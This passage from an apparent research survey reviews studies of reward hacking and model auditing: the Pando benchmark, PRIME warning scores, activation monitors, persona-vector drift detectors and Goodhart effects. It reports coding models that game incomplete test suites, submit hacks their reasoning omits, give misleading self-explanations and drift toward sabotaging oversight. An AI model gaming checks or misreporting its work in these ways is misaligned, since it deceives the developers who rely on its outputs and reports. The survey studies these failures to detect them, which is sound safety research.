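Ablation can make a concept look more or less important to a behaviour than it is. The altered activation may be one that the model never produces in normal use, and *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* reports that one model produced nonsense after ablation. If a behaviour disappears because the model has broken, we learn nothing about the concept. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) uses a sensible control, also ablating a direction that had failed earlier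 validation checks. If that changes the behaviour too, the intervention is disturbing the model in some general way.

The opposite error occurs when several features carry the same information, because removing one leaves the others in place. For this reason, *Many Are My Names* (2026) favours steering, which means adding a feature's direction, or its reverse, to the activations and watching what appears. However, steering also pushes the model into unfamiliar states.

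### Pando: 720 models with known rules

Interpretability methods often look useful in tests where asking the model would have worked just as well. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder and present a benchmark built to remove it. They trained 720 small models, each of which makes yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule that the researchers know.

One group of models decides whether to buy a car, another whether to watch a film, and another whether a request breaks a policy. Each input describes ten fields, such as a car's price, brand and condition. The hidden rule is a randomly generated decision tree that uses one to four of these fields. For example, a model might answer yes only when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk exceeds 70. The researchers trained every model on 100,000 examples, starting from the same 2-billion-parameter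 base, Gemma 2, and kept only the models that followed their rule on more than 95% of fresh cases.

A third of the models learned to add a short, correct reason to each answer. Another third learned to give reasons from a different decision tree, which shares no fields with the real one, so their explanations do not describe how they decide. The rest learned to answer without giving a reason.

To score a method, the researchers show an auditing agent a model's answers to ten random inputs. The agent may also get one kind of evidence about those ten cases, either the model's prefilled explanations or the output of one interpretability tool. GPT-5.1 turns this material into a written rule, and GPT-4.1 applies the rule to the remaining 90 inputs. The score is the share of the model's decisions on those 90 inputs that GPT-4.1 predicts correctly.

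#### A limit on what internal evidence can add

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on the possible gain. Let D be the record of the model's answers, V its explanation, W the internal evidence, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. Let Acc\* be the accuracy of the best possible predictor. Then

0 ≤ Acc\*(D, V, W) − Acc\*(D, V) ≤ √(I/2),

where I is the information that W adds about Y for someone who already has D, V and X. Its unit is the nat, which is like a bit but uses natural logarithms. A yes-or-no answer that nobody can predict carries about 0.69 nats.

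To prove this, let η be the probability of "yes" given D, V and X, and η′ the probability after adding W. The best predictor always picks the more likely answer, so its accuracy is the average of ½ + |η − ½|. Adding W can therefore raise accuracy by at most the average of |η′ − η|. By Pinsker's inequality, |η′ − η| is at most the square root of half the divergence between the two distributions. The average divergence is I, and moving the average inside the square root can only loosen the limit, so W raises accuracy by at most √(I/2).

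To raise accuracy by g, the tool must supply information I of at least 2g² nats. A gain of five percentage points therefore requires at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats, which is less than 1% of the information in an unpredictable yes-or-no answer. For example, if the auditor would otherwise have a 50% chance of being right and the tool moves the probability of "yes" to either 55% or 45%, the tool supplies about 0.005 nats and the auditor is right five percentage points more often. If the auditor is already 90% sure and the tool moves that to 85% or 95%, it also supplies information, but accuracy does not rise because the auditor's best guess stays the same.

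The limit therefore rules out very little by itself. It means that a tool that only repeats what is in the transcript and explanation can't help an ideal predictor, but such a tool may still help real auditors by pointing to something they overlooked in the transcript.

#### The results

The table shows the percentage of decisions predicted correctly, averaged over 240 models in each column. The 90% confidence intervals are about plus or minus two percentage points.

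| Evidence added to the ten examples | No explanation | Faithful explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Prefilled answer | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

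When models explain themselves faithfully, asking them gives 81.8%, compared with 79.4% for the best internal method. When the explanations are misleading, asking gives 73.1%, slightly worse than ignoring the explanations. Relevance patching barely depends on what the model writes about itself, and with misleading explanations it reaches 78.7%, 3.7 points more than the ten examples alone. Most other internal methods add almost nothing. In two of the three columns, circuit tracing, which draws a graph of how features influence one another on the way to the output, does worse than no extra evidence.

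Relevance patching clearly beats the ten examples alone in the first two columns, where the intervals do not overlap. With misleading explanations the intervals overlap slightly, so that result is less certain. For models without explanations, relevance patching beat the examples alone in all three scenarios. It was also much better at finding which fields matter. For models without explanations, its F1 score was 78.4%, compared with 61.6% for the examples alone. F1 combines how many of the named fields are right with how many of the right fields are named. Much of this advantage disappeared in the final predictions, because the auditing agent still had to work out the exact thresholds and how the fields combine. The lead was largest when data were scarce. With three examples instead of ten, relevance patching was about ten points ahead on models that gave no explanation or a misleading one.

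Another of the benchmark's baselines, a program that uses no internal evidence and no language model, makes the gain look smaller. It generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that contradict the ten examples, and takes a vote among the rest. With misleading explanations it scored 78.5%, practically the same as relevance patching. The comparison is not fair, because an auditor of a real system would not know in advance that the rule was a small decision tree. But it shows that the ten examples contained more information than GPT-5.1 extracted from them, and some of the benefit of relevance patching may have come from directing GPT-5.1 to the right part of the behavioural record. For models without explanations, relevance patching scored 2.6 points higher than the voting program.

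Zhong and colleagues gave an AI research agent about 25 hours and $600 to improve the auditing method. The best of the 78 variants it tried beat relevance patching by only one or two points, mostly within the margin of error.

### Why most of the tools added nothing

To explain the results, the researchers examined the importance scores that each tool gave to five fields in 80 of the car-buying models. They asked how much of the variation in these scores came from the field itself, such as brand or colour, and how much more came from whether the hidden rule used that field.

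For relevance patching, whether the rule used a field explained an additional 55.5% of the variation, and the field's identity explained 3.4%. For gradient attribution, the figures were 19.0% and 5.3%. For the logit lens, they were 2.3% and 46.8%. For the sparse autoencoders, whether the rule used a field explained at most 2.1%. The logit lens and the sparse autoencoders gave similar output whatever rule the model had learned.

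One of the models had a simple rule, which was to buy the car if it was used. When the model was shown a used white BMW, relevance patching gave the highest score to condition (7.85), followed by price (6.82), with colour last (0.91). That is useful, though price scored nearly as high as condition despite having no role in the rule. A sparse autoencoder produced a long list of features for BMWs, car models and vehicle safety, along with some for condition. These features all describe the input correctly, but they do not show that condition decided the answer and the brand did not. The prefilled answer did not help either, because the model produced nothing after "yes, because".

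In a personal recap of *Pando*, one of its authors attributes this to the difference between what a model represents and what it does. The author also concedes that the researchers did not tune the logit lens, sparse autoencoders or circuit tracer to the 720 models, partly because of the cost, so these tools might do better with more work. The advantage of the gradient methods may not carry over to real audits, because each field in Pando corresponds neatly to a few words of the input. A coding model's decision, by contrast, might depend on the fact that no test uses an empty list, and no word in the prompt stands for that. For this reason, the author trusts the negative results more than the positive ones.

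### Behaviours that nobody planted

Tests on models with planted rules might make interpretability tools look better or worse than they are. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools on odd behaviours that nobody had deliberately trained into the models. Their system runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real user conversations, and has a second model pick out unexpected responses. An investigating agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and collects new responses to each version to see which edits remove the behaviour. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the two parameters a and b, the error appeared in 1 of 30.

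Each experiment provides a claim known to be true or false, such as that renaming the parameters would change the model's description of the function. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 to estimate the probability of each claim, first from the transcript alone and then with access to an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in free text. None of the three tools improved its predictions for either of the two models studied. The result was the same with two other predictor models and after an overnight automated search for better prompts and settings. Several of the researchers had helped develop the tools, so they had no obvious reason to want this outcome.

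The tools changed the predictor's answers, but the cases where they misled it cancelled out those where they helped. Their output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated that the part of the prompt caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the claims in which an edit changed the behaviour.

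By contrast, similar tools have succeeded in audits of models with planted secrets. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted secret shows up in the activations as a concept absent from the prompt, so an auditor can look for anything out of place. An ordinary behaviour, however, is usually caused by something in the prompt. When a coding model writes special cases for its tests, for example, the tests are already in the prompt, so the auditor learns nothing from a tool that reports "tests".

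Defenders of these tools reply that the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, which researchers then check by other means. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder helped explain a model's behaviour. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the explanation from a description of the behaviour alone. In one case, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

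The experiment did not include gradient attribution or relevance patching, the only internal methods that helped in Pando. It also excluded ablation and steering, because a predictor that can intervene on the model comes close to running the experiment whose result it has to predict. Methods that test what drives a decision may therefore do better on natural behaviours than methods that read representations, but neither study has shown this. The main alternative to them is the prompt-editing procedure itself, which is purely behavioural, identifies causes directly and costs about one or two dollars per investigation.

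### What the gain is worth for each kind of failure

Behavioural methods work best on statistical proxy failure, where nothing in the system works against the auditor. The model that Beigi and colleagues trained wrote out its loophole in its reasoning. When explanations are that open, Pando suggests that reading them works better than every internal method and takes fewer resources. Changing the tests and rerunning the model would identify the cause of most special-casing. Internal evidence is more useful when the model has no good explanation of what it does. This can easily happen without any hostility, because training on test results alone does not reward explanations. The nearest equivalent is the models in Pando that never learned to explain themselves, for which relevance patching was 3.3 points better than asking.

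Internal evidence is most useful in adversarial proxy failure, where the model's account of itself may be false. When explanations were misleading, relevance patching beat asking the model by 5.6 points. An auditor who suspected the explanations could recover 1.9 of those points by ignoring them, so the tool itself contributed 3.7. That gain is real but small, and the auditor still gets about one decision in five wrong, on average, for rules that use at most four fields.

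The second premise therefore holds only in part. Some internal evidence improves on predictions from behaviour alone, but most of the methods tested do not. Reading off what a model represents has been much less useful than measuring what its decision depends on.

Pando may also be easier than a real adversarial case. Its models were trained to give misleading explanations, which always described the same false rule. A system that chose to mislead could adjust its story to the question or to the person asking. Every Pando model also applied its hidden rule on all ten inputs the auditor saw, so its decisions were reliable evidence even when its explanations were not. The decisions of a coding model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test would be misleading too. The ten examples would then be less informative, and a tool that analyses only those examples might also be less useful,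 because the computation behind the bad behaviour might not have run in any of them. The Pando models are also tiny by current standards, so they can't show whether the gain grows or shrinks in systems large enough to have aims they would have reason to hide.

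## Warning signs before a proxy visibly fails

The third premise in the case for studying learned goals is that when a proxy fails statistically, a goal estimate should give warning before the damage shows. For the coding model, some measurement has to change while the test results still look good, so that the developers have time to repair the tests, change the training or stop it.

The damage may also spread beyond programming. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to hack rewards in the company's production training went on to misbehave in unrelated evaluations.

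### What a model learns before it hacks

Beigi and colleagues looked for an early change of this kind in the models they trained on an incomplete test suite. They tracked a capability they call Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation (PRIME), which has three components. Correctness self-assessment is judging whether a program solves the task, proxy recognition is predicting whether an incomplete test suite would accept it, and exploit reasoning is identifying how a wrong program could pass. A model can also use all three to write code that satisfies both the tests and the task.

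The researchers measured the components in three ways. First, two judge models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the reasoning that the coding model wrote on training problems and scored each component from 0 to 5. Second, at each checkpoint, the researchers showed the coding model a task with a finished program, but no test results, and asked whether the program solved the task, whether a limited evaluator would accept it, and whether some concrete mechanism would let it pass without solving the task. The same judges scored its answers. Third, the researchers built a concept vector for each component and measured how far the coding model's activations extended along it.

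Human annotators checked 600 of the judges' scores and agreed with 92% of them. Direct questions revealed more than the reasoning traces did. About a third of the exploit reasoning in the model's answers was missing from the traces it wrote while solving problems, so a monitor that read only the traces would have missed it.

The fullest results come from Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, a 14-billion-parameter coding model. Its pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 0.86. Its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near training step 100, then fell to 0.12, by which time nearly 65% of its programs were hacks. The table shows the training step at which each component first passed a fixed threshold.

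| Component | Activation directions | Direct questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness self-assessment | 22 | 27 |
| Proxy recognition | 43 | 47 |
| Exploit reasoning | 96 | 103 |

Sustained hacking began around step 164, the first time at least 25% of programs were hacks at two evaluations in a row.

To get a single warning signal, the researchers put their three questions to the model about a fixed set of n known hacks and computed

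Φ = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[Cᵢ ≥ 4 and Pᵢ ≥ 4 and Eᵢ ≥ 4].

Here Cᵢ, Pᵢ and Eᵢ are the judges' scores for the model's answers about hack i, and the bracket equals 1 if all three conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Φ is therefore the share of known hacks that the model can fully explain. Φ passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking. Sustained hacking was more than 60 steps away when Φ was 0.15 and at most 20 steps away when Φ was about 0.55.

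The best evidence for the third premise comes from models that were rarely hacking when they were measured. Beigi and colleagues grouped 200 checkpoints from before sustained hacking began by their current hack rate and their Φ. Checkpoints with a hack rate below 5% but a high Φ reached an average hack rate of 37% twenty steps later. Checkpoints that were already hacking 15% to 30% of the time but had a low Φ reached only 25%. A developer who ranked these two groups by their current hack rate would have misjudged which one would hack more later.

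### How much warning the score gives

The 40-step lead is over frequent hacking, and rare hacks came earlier. By step 40 in the sorting example, the model had already returned the object that counts as equal to anything. The score on the complete tests also started to fall soon after step 100, before Φ reached 0.35. Few developers have a complete suite, but a modest set of extra tests might have detected part of that fall. The researchers compared Φ with the current hack rate, but the score on the complete tests would have been a harder baseline to beat.

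Correctness self-assessment is also a weak warning sign. The judges are instructed to reward a clear, well-argued verdict on whether a program is correct, even if the verdict is wrong. At step 40, the model still called the known hacks correct solutions in most of its reasoning about them. The early onset at step 27 therefore shows that the model had begun to give definite verdicts, not that it could tell hacks from solutions. Exploit reasoning is more informative because a model scores highly only if it names a specific mechanism, and exploit reasoning still appeared about 60 steps before sustained hacking.

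Another problem is that Φ and the hack rate both rise as training goes on, so among quiet checkpoints, those with a high Φ will tend to be later and closer to the onset of hacking anyway. Grouping checkpoints by current hack rate does not remove this effect, and a developer with records of earlier runs might get a decent forecast from the step number alone. Φ does not depend only on the step number, though. When the researchers replaced the reward with random numbers at about step 180, Φ fell from 0.74 to about 0.15 over the next 70 steps. The 40-step lead also comes from trajectories averaged over runs, so it doesn't show how often a single run would give that much notice.

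### Forecasting from behaviour alone

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) show how good a forecast can be without questions about exploits or access to activations. They recorded 325 reinforcement-learning runs on programming problems with two models, of 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. A model could pass by writing its own version of the testing function in one environment, and by hard-coding the answers to the example tests in the prompt in the other.

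Their simulator ignores the network's weights. For each problem, it keeps the probabilities that the model will write a correct program, a hack or something else. At each simulated step, it draws a batch of programs B from these probabilities S and updates them by a rule of the form

S_next ∝ α(B) ⊙ S + β(B),

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The term α strengthens or weakens tendencies the model already has. The term β allows a rewarded hack on one problem to make hacks on other problems more likely. Deng and colleagues fitted both terms to ten runs of the small model and then simulated eight training recipes for the larger one, which varied such things as the order of problems and the number of attempts at each.

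Deng and colleagues defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the programs were hacks. The simulator's median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Using five real runs of the same recipe to predict the next five gave a larger error of 23.5%, which also shows how much onset varies by chance. The initial hack rate was a poor predictor, because some models that hacked more at the start reached onset later. They then used the simulator to choose four orderings of the problems. In real training, onset came 96.6% later with these than with four standard orderings.

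This seriously challenges the third premise, because the warning comes before training starts and doesn't require an estimate of what the model pursues. But the simulator needs earlier runs on the same problems and a detector that already recognises the hack, which in these experiments relied on a full set of tests. It can predict when a known loophole will take over, but it can't detect that a model has found a new one.

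PRIME has a milder version of the same limitation. Beigi and colleagues computed Φ on hacks that exploited loopholes they had planted. A developer could ask the same three questions about any program but would not know which programs to ask about. Some evidence suggests that the signal extends further. The activation directions still separated high-scoring from low-scoring answers on a type of loophole not used to construct them, at 0.81 to 0.86, where 0.5 would be chance.

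### A capability or a goal?

At about step 180, with Φ at 0.74 and the hack rate at 0.40, Beigi and colleagues copied the model and continued training the copies with different rewards, without telling them of any change. One copy trained on the complete tests, in effect restoring the true reward. Its hack rate fell to 0.06 within 20 steps and then to 0.03, but Φ stayed near 0.73. After 80 steps, the researchers brought back the incomplete tests, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

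An auditor who tested the model just before the switch back would have found that it rarely exploited the tests, although Φ showed that it could relapse quickly. But an alarm set at a Φ of 0.35 would also have sounded throughout those 80 steps, when the model was behaving well almost all the time. This is because Φ measures whether the model has learned how to exploit the tests, while the reward determines whether it does so.

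The same gap between Φ and hacking appears across models. Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest Φ in a comparison of model families, at 0.82, but it hacked less than the other instruction-tuned models. Instruction tuning raised Φ in all three families. A high score may not indicate a tendency to hack, because the questions invite the model to find a flaw in someone else's program, and a conscientious code reviewer would also score highly on them.

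Other copies of the model provide better evidence of a goal. The researchers closed two of the three loopholes, trying every combination. Sixty steps later, the hack rate through the remaining loophole was between 0.49 and 0.61, and the model had become better at explaining that loophole 12 to 17 steps before it used it more. A model that pursues passing the tests would probably switch methods like this. But the switch happened during further training, which would have strengthened any hack that still earned reward, even if the model had only separate habits. To distinguish a goal from separate habits, the researchers would have to see the model change methods without further training, for example after learning something new about its grader, as in the experiments by Højmark and colleagues.

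OpenAI reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models also reason explicitly about what their graders want, so this behavior is not confined to small models on rigged tests. PRIME only partly provides the warning described in the third premise. It shows that a proxy is at risk in one controlled setting by measuring what the model knows how to do, but it leaves open whether the model is trying to do it.

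### Reading the same signs from activations

The activation directions gave the earliest signal, by four to seven steps. Beigi and colleagues built them from the model at step 200, when hacking was already common, and then applied them to earlier checkpoints. This shows that the signal was present at step 22, but nobody training the model then could have had those directions.

A developer could reuse directions from an earlier run, though they might not fit the new one. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), directions for traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, kept changing during pre-training before they settled. Reinforcement learning changes a model less than pre-training does, but a direction taken from one checkpoint may still measure something slightly different at another.

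The activation evidence also depends on the questions. The researchers built each direction by sorting examples by the scores the model's answers received, so a mistake in the questioning would carry over into the directions.

Ablation provides causal evidence, which the questions can't. Removing the directions for all three components lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions did. The model's coding accuracy without an evaluator fell only from 0.61 to 0.59, while removing a direction linked to coding success cut it to 0.44. However, the model did not become honest. It also wrote fewer programs that passed the incomplete tests by doing part of the real job, and more that failed. Beigi and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence that the directions help cause test-directed behaviour, not as a remedy.

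### From mistaken hacks to knowing ones

At step 40 of training, the model called the hack a correct solution in 82% of its reasoning about the fixed set of hacks, and admitted that the output was wrong in 11%. By step 200, these figures were 14% and 74%. Uncertainty was most common between these steps. The programs were the same throughout, so the change was in the model.

The sorting example was therefore typical. Statistical failure gradually became something closer to adversarial failure, and no single step separates hacks made by mistake from hacks made knowingly.

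The model at step 200 still isn't a full adversary. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of models that can edit both their programs and the tests, separates reward hacking, which a flawed proxy can produce on its own, from scheming, which requires deliberate deception. It leaves open whether one can lead to the other. Beigi and colleagues found only one element of deception, knowing that the output is wrong.

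A model can also stop mentioning its hacks without trying to hide them. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, trained several open models on hackable programming tasks. In runs with a stronger penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour, a 32-billion-parameter model more often tried to solve the problem properly in its reasoning and then submitted a hack that the reasoning never mentioned. The researchers suspect that the model had partly memorised the hack. A developer who relied on admissions in the reasoning would get no warning from such a model, and the omission would not show that the model was deceiving anyone.

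### Detecting a hack while the model writes it

A monitor can also work within a single answer. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, tested this on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Falcon families. They trained one version of each model on ordinary instructions, another on reward-hacking answers, and others on mixtures in which 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% of the examples were hacks.

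The monitor passes activations from the last four layers through a sparse autoencoder, and a simple classifier converts the resulting features into a probability p that the activation came from a reward-hacking model. The monitor then averages over the words in the reasoning, or in the answer if there is no reasoning, and over the layers:

P(hack) = average over layers ℓ of [average over words t of p(t, ℓ)].

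The monitor flags the answer if the result is at least 0.5. Wilhelm and colleagues trained it only on the two pure versions, so the mixtures tested whether it would work on models it had not seen.

They compared its decisions with GPT-4o's judgments of the finished answers. On the mixtures, F1, a score that reflects both catching hacks and avoiding false alarms, ranged from 0.760 for the Llama model with 5% hacking data to 0.946 for the one with 50%. On the pure hacking versions, it was 0.961 for Llama, 0.903 for Falcon and 0.784 for Qwen.

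The timing of the signal varied by model. In Llama, it was strongest near the start of the reasoning and then declined, so a developer could in principle stop the answer early. In Qwen, it rose towards the end, leaving little time to act. In Falcon, the pattern depended on how much hacking data the model had learned from. Asking for step-by-step reasoning strengthened the signal in Llama and Falcon models trained on data with 5% or 10% hacks, but not in models trained only on ordinary instructions.

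These F1 scores are hard to interpret without knowing how common hacks were. If 82% of the answers were hacks, a monitor that flagged everything would score 0.9. The classifier also learned to tell which version of the model had produced an activation, whether or not the answer was a hack, so it may partly detect the style of the hacking dataset. Because the study used GPT-4o's judgments as the ground truth, it can show that activations reveal hacks faster, but not that they reveal hacks a reader of the finished answer would miss. The models had also learned from ready-made examples of hacking, unlike a coding model that discovers a loophole through its reward.

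### When hacking spreads

How far reward hacking leads to wider misbehaviour depends on the model and the training. Golechha and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's result with open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. They told the models about three loopholes, either in the prompt or by first training them on about 70,000 invented documents. When the prompt described the loopholes, every model learned to hack in most runs. After training on the documents alone, the two Olmo models learned to hack but the two GPT-OSS models did not.

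Misbehaviour was much less consistent than hacking. In the four Olmo runs that used documents alone, the rate of misaligned responses averaged between 5.7% and 12.8% over six evaluations. Most of the increase came from one evaluation, Frame Colleague, where the rate reached 65% in one run. When the researchers combined documents and prompts, the largest GPT-OSS model misbehaved less than its baseline.

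In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two large open models, GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, on a varied set of hackable tasks. The models learned to reward hack without becoming egregiously misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found that reward hacking on real coding tasks did not make a model broadly malicious but did increase deception and sabotage of oversight.

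PRIME seems to be related to this spread. Beigi and colleagues asked each checkpoint a set of questions unrelated to programming, and Φ accounted for 77% of the variation in misaligned answers. Φ also began to rise about 45 steps before the misaligned answers did. Both grew during training, though, so much of the correlation could come from the shared trend.

In their survey, Wang and colleagues suggest that the spread may happen because a model learns to treat its evaluator as separate from the task, then applies this lesson elsewhere. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) point to a conflict between what a model believes and what training makes it say. They trained copies of a 27-billion-parameter model on answers to mathematics problems, with the answers ranging from slightly wrong to nonsensical. The share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose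 from 4% to over 60% as the training answers became more wrong. The coding model at step 200 was in a similar position, because it earned reward for programs it could recognise as wrong. If this conflict explains the spread, the change in the coding model's reasoning could be an early sign of wider misalignment, though nobody has tested that link directly.

### Tracking drift in a model's traits

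Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors to follow this kind of change. A persona vector is a concept vector for a trait such as evil or sycophancy. If d is its direction, scaled to length 1, and h̄ₖ is the model's average activation on neutral prompts at checkpoint k, the drift since the start of training is

Δs = (h̄ₖ − h̄₀) · d.

According to Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' summary of this work, the drift correlated strongly with how much the trained model later displayed the trait. They also report that passing a dataset through the original model and measuring it along the same directions could flag suspicious data before training.

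*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tests how well drift works as an alarm. The researchers trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on datasets such as risky financial advice, and counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. A monitor that used one persona vector, for evil, missed 3.7% of the dangerous checkpoints but raised false alarms on 25.5% of the safe ones. The researchers' monitor, which tracked seven traits together, including honesty, power-seeking and willingness to accept correction, missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the safe ones.

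It rarely gave advance notice, however. In 24 dangerous training runs, it sounded before the model's behaviour crossed the 6% line in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. The average lead was 0.4 steps. It is useful as a check that takes few resources, for deciding when to run a full behavioural evaluation, which is mainly how Nghiem and colleagues present it. The 40-step lead for PRIME came from different training and measurements, so it should not be taken as typical of internal signals.

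The monitor also depends on being trained on the relevant kinds of harmful data. The researchers trained it on runs whose outcomes they knew, and when they left out nearly all the harmful datasets, it missed 68% of the dangerous checkpoints. A monitor that starts from a clean model also failed on models that were already misaligned. Harmless training can cause large drift too. In two of the four models, training on harmless sports advice caused 72% and 65% as much drift as training on dangerous advice, and the monitor had to use the pattern across traits to tell them apart.

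The OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, rather than traits chosen in advance, to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after training on bad advice. They ranked the features by how much they had increased and steered the model with the top candidates to see which ones changed its behaviour. A "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect. It sometimes showed that a training procedure would cause misalignment before sampled answers did, and the researchers propose this kind of check as an early-warning system. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes another internal detector, CANARY, whose author claims that data with less than 7.5% harmful content leaves no visible trace in a model's answers. If that is correct, behavioural tests would miss the early stages of contamination. The same paper objects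 that neither CANARY nor the trait monitors come with a null test, which would show what the detector outputs when nothing has changed. Nghiem and colleagues' comparison with harmless training partly serves as one.

Using persona vectors to flag training data is more ambitious, because it would prevent the drift altogether. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that this works for blatant errors. The more wrong a dataset's answers were, the further the dataset extended along the directions for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism. They then tried a harder case with 12 recent news events whose true outcomes the model already knew. For each event, they wrote two datasets that taught the same false outcome. One came from instructions to assert the falsehood and never admit it, and the other described a world in which the outcome was true. The second dataset caused less misalignment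 for 11 of the 12 events.

Persona vectors flagged both versions as false but did not show which was more harmful. Ordinary filters did worse: one safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of either dataset, and a judge model flagged at most 1.2%, although both caught most of the openly dangerous medical and financial advice. Misalignment did track how strongly the model still believed the true outcome after training, as measured with a truthfulness probe. For the datasets written from instructions, this measure's correlation with misaligned answers across the events was 0.96. Developers can measure this only after training, so screening a dataset this way would require training a trial copy of the model on it first.

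## Proxy failures that learned goals do not explain

Researchers use PRIME scores and persona vectors to look for problems in the model being trained, either in what it can explain or in how its activations have shifted. Some statistical failures come from the proxy measure instead, and would happen even if the model pursued exactly what its designers want.

### Luck in the winning score

Suppose a developer asks a coding model for many programs and keeps the one that scores highest on an incomplete test suite. Let U be the score, V the program's real worth, and N the luck of which inputs the tests happen to cover:

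U = V + N.

Let V and N be independent and normally distributed with mean zero, so that a negative value just means "below average". If the winner scores u, its expected worth is

E[V | U = u] = u · var(V) / (var(V) + var(N)).

For normal variables with mean zero, the best prediction of V given U = u is u times cov(V, U)/var(U). Because V and N are independent, cov(V, U) equals var(V), and var(U) equals var(V) + var(N). If V and N have equal variances, the multiplier is one half. On average, a program that scores 4 is then worth 2, and the other 2 points are luck.

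This calculation does not depend on what the model was trying to do. An auditor who proved that the model pursues working code would still have to discount the score. The proof might change the average worth assumed for the model's programs. If that average is 1 rather than 0, a program that scores 4 is worth 1 + (4 − 1)/2 = 2.5 on average. But the developer could learn the average by thoroughly checking a sample of programs, and neither method shows which programs scored high by luck.

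Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the Goodhart effects because every inexact metric is subject to it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* notes that if this were the only kind of failure, the true reward would always rise with the proxy, only more slowly. In that case, the developer should still pick the top scorer but expect less from it than its score suggests.

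### Scores beyond their range

In the experiments of that paper, the true reward rose and then fell, so something besides well-behaved noise was at work. The researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and then optimized a language model against the smaller ones. They measured how far this moved the language model from its starting point by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. When they optimized by sampling n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, the true reward closely followed

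R(d) = d(α − βd).

The coefficient α sets the initial gain, which noise has already reduced. The researchers attribute β mostly to extremal failure, because the reward model becomes less reliable as answers move away from those it was trained on. The true reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), so halving β doubles the maximum true reward. The researchers chose this formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it also fitted a later test with n up to 60,000.

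β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, but the size of the language model hardly mattered. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters ended up with almost the same gap between proxy and true reward. Two sizes are few, but the result suggests that the damage depended mainly on the measure. Once a developer has fitted α and β to runs where the true reward is known, the formula predicts when quality will peak without any estimate of what the model pursues.

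A goal estimate would sometimes still help. If longer answers were better throughout the reward model's training data, it may keep rewarding length after extra words stop being useful, and an auditor might find that the language model now pursues length. But extremal failure doesn't require a misdirected goal. Suppose the coding model does pursue working code and, as it improves, begins to write programs that run many operations at once. Tests designed for step-by-step programs rarely catch faults that depend on timing. The pass rate would stay high while more programs failed in use, and the auditor would find no change in the model's goal.

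In this situation, the developer needs to know that the model's outputs have left the range where the proxy was reliable. Some diagnostics detect this from internal states, without any claim about goals. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, introduced an early one. They trained a reward model that compresses each answer into a short vector of at most 128 numbers, which keeps information that predicts human preferences and discards the rest. Their Cluster Separation Index compares these vectors before and during reinforcement learning:

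1. Group the current model's answers into clusters of similar vectors.
2. For each cluster i, measure the distance δᵢ from its centre to the nearest answer that the model gave before reinforcement learning.
3. Weight each distance by the number of answers in the cluster, |Cᵢ|, and add them up:

CSI = Σᵢ |Cᵢ| δᵢ.

When the researchers trained a model against an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. A developer could stop training when the index jumps. The method depends on the compressed vectors, because in ordinary reward models outliers are only weakly related to reward hacking. The index also reacts with some delay. The researchers tested the method on models of up to 7 billion parameters and used GPT-4 to decide which answers were hacks.

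The index has no natural alarm level. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced it with a statistical test. For an answer with vector s, they compute the Mahalanobis distance

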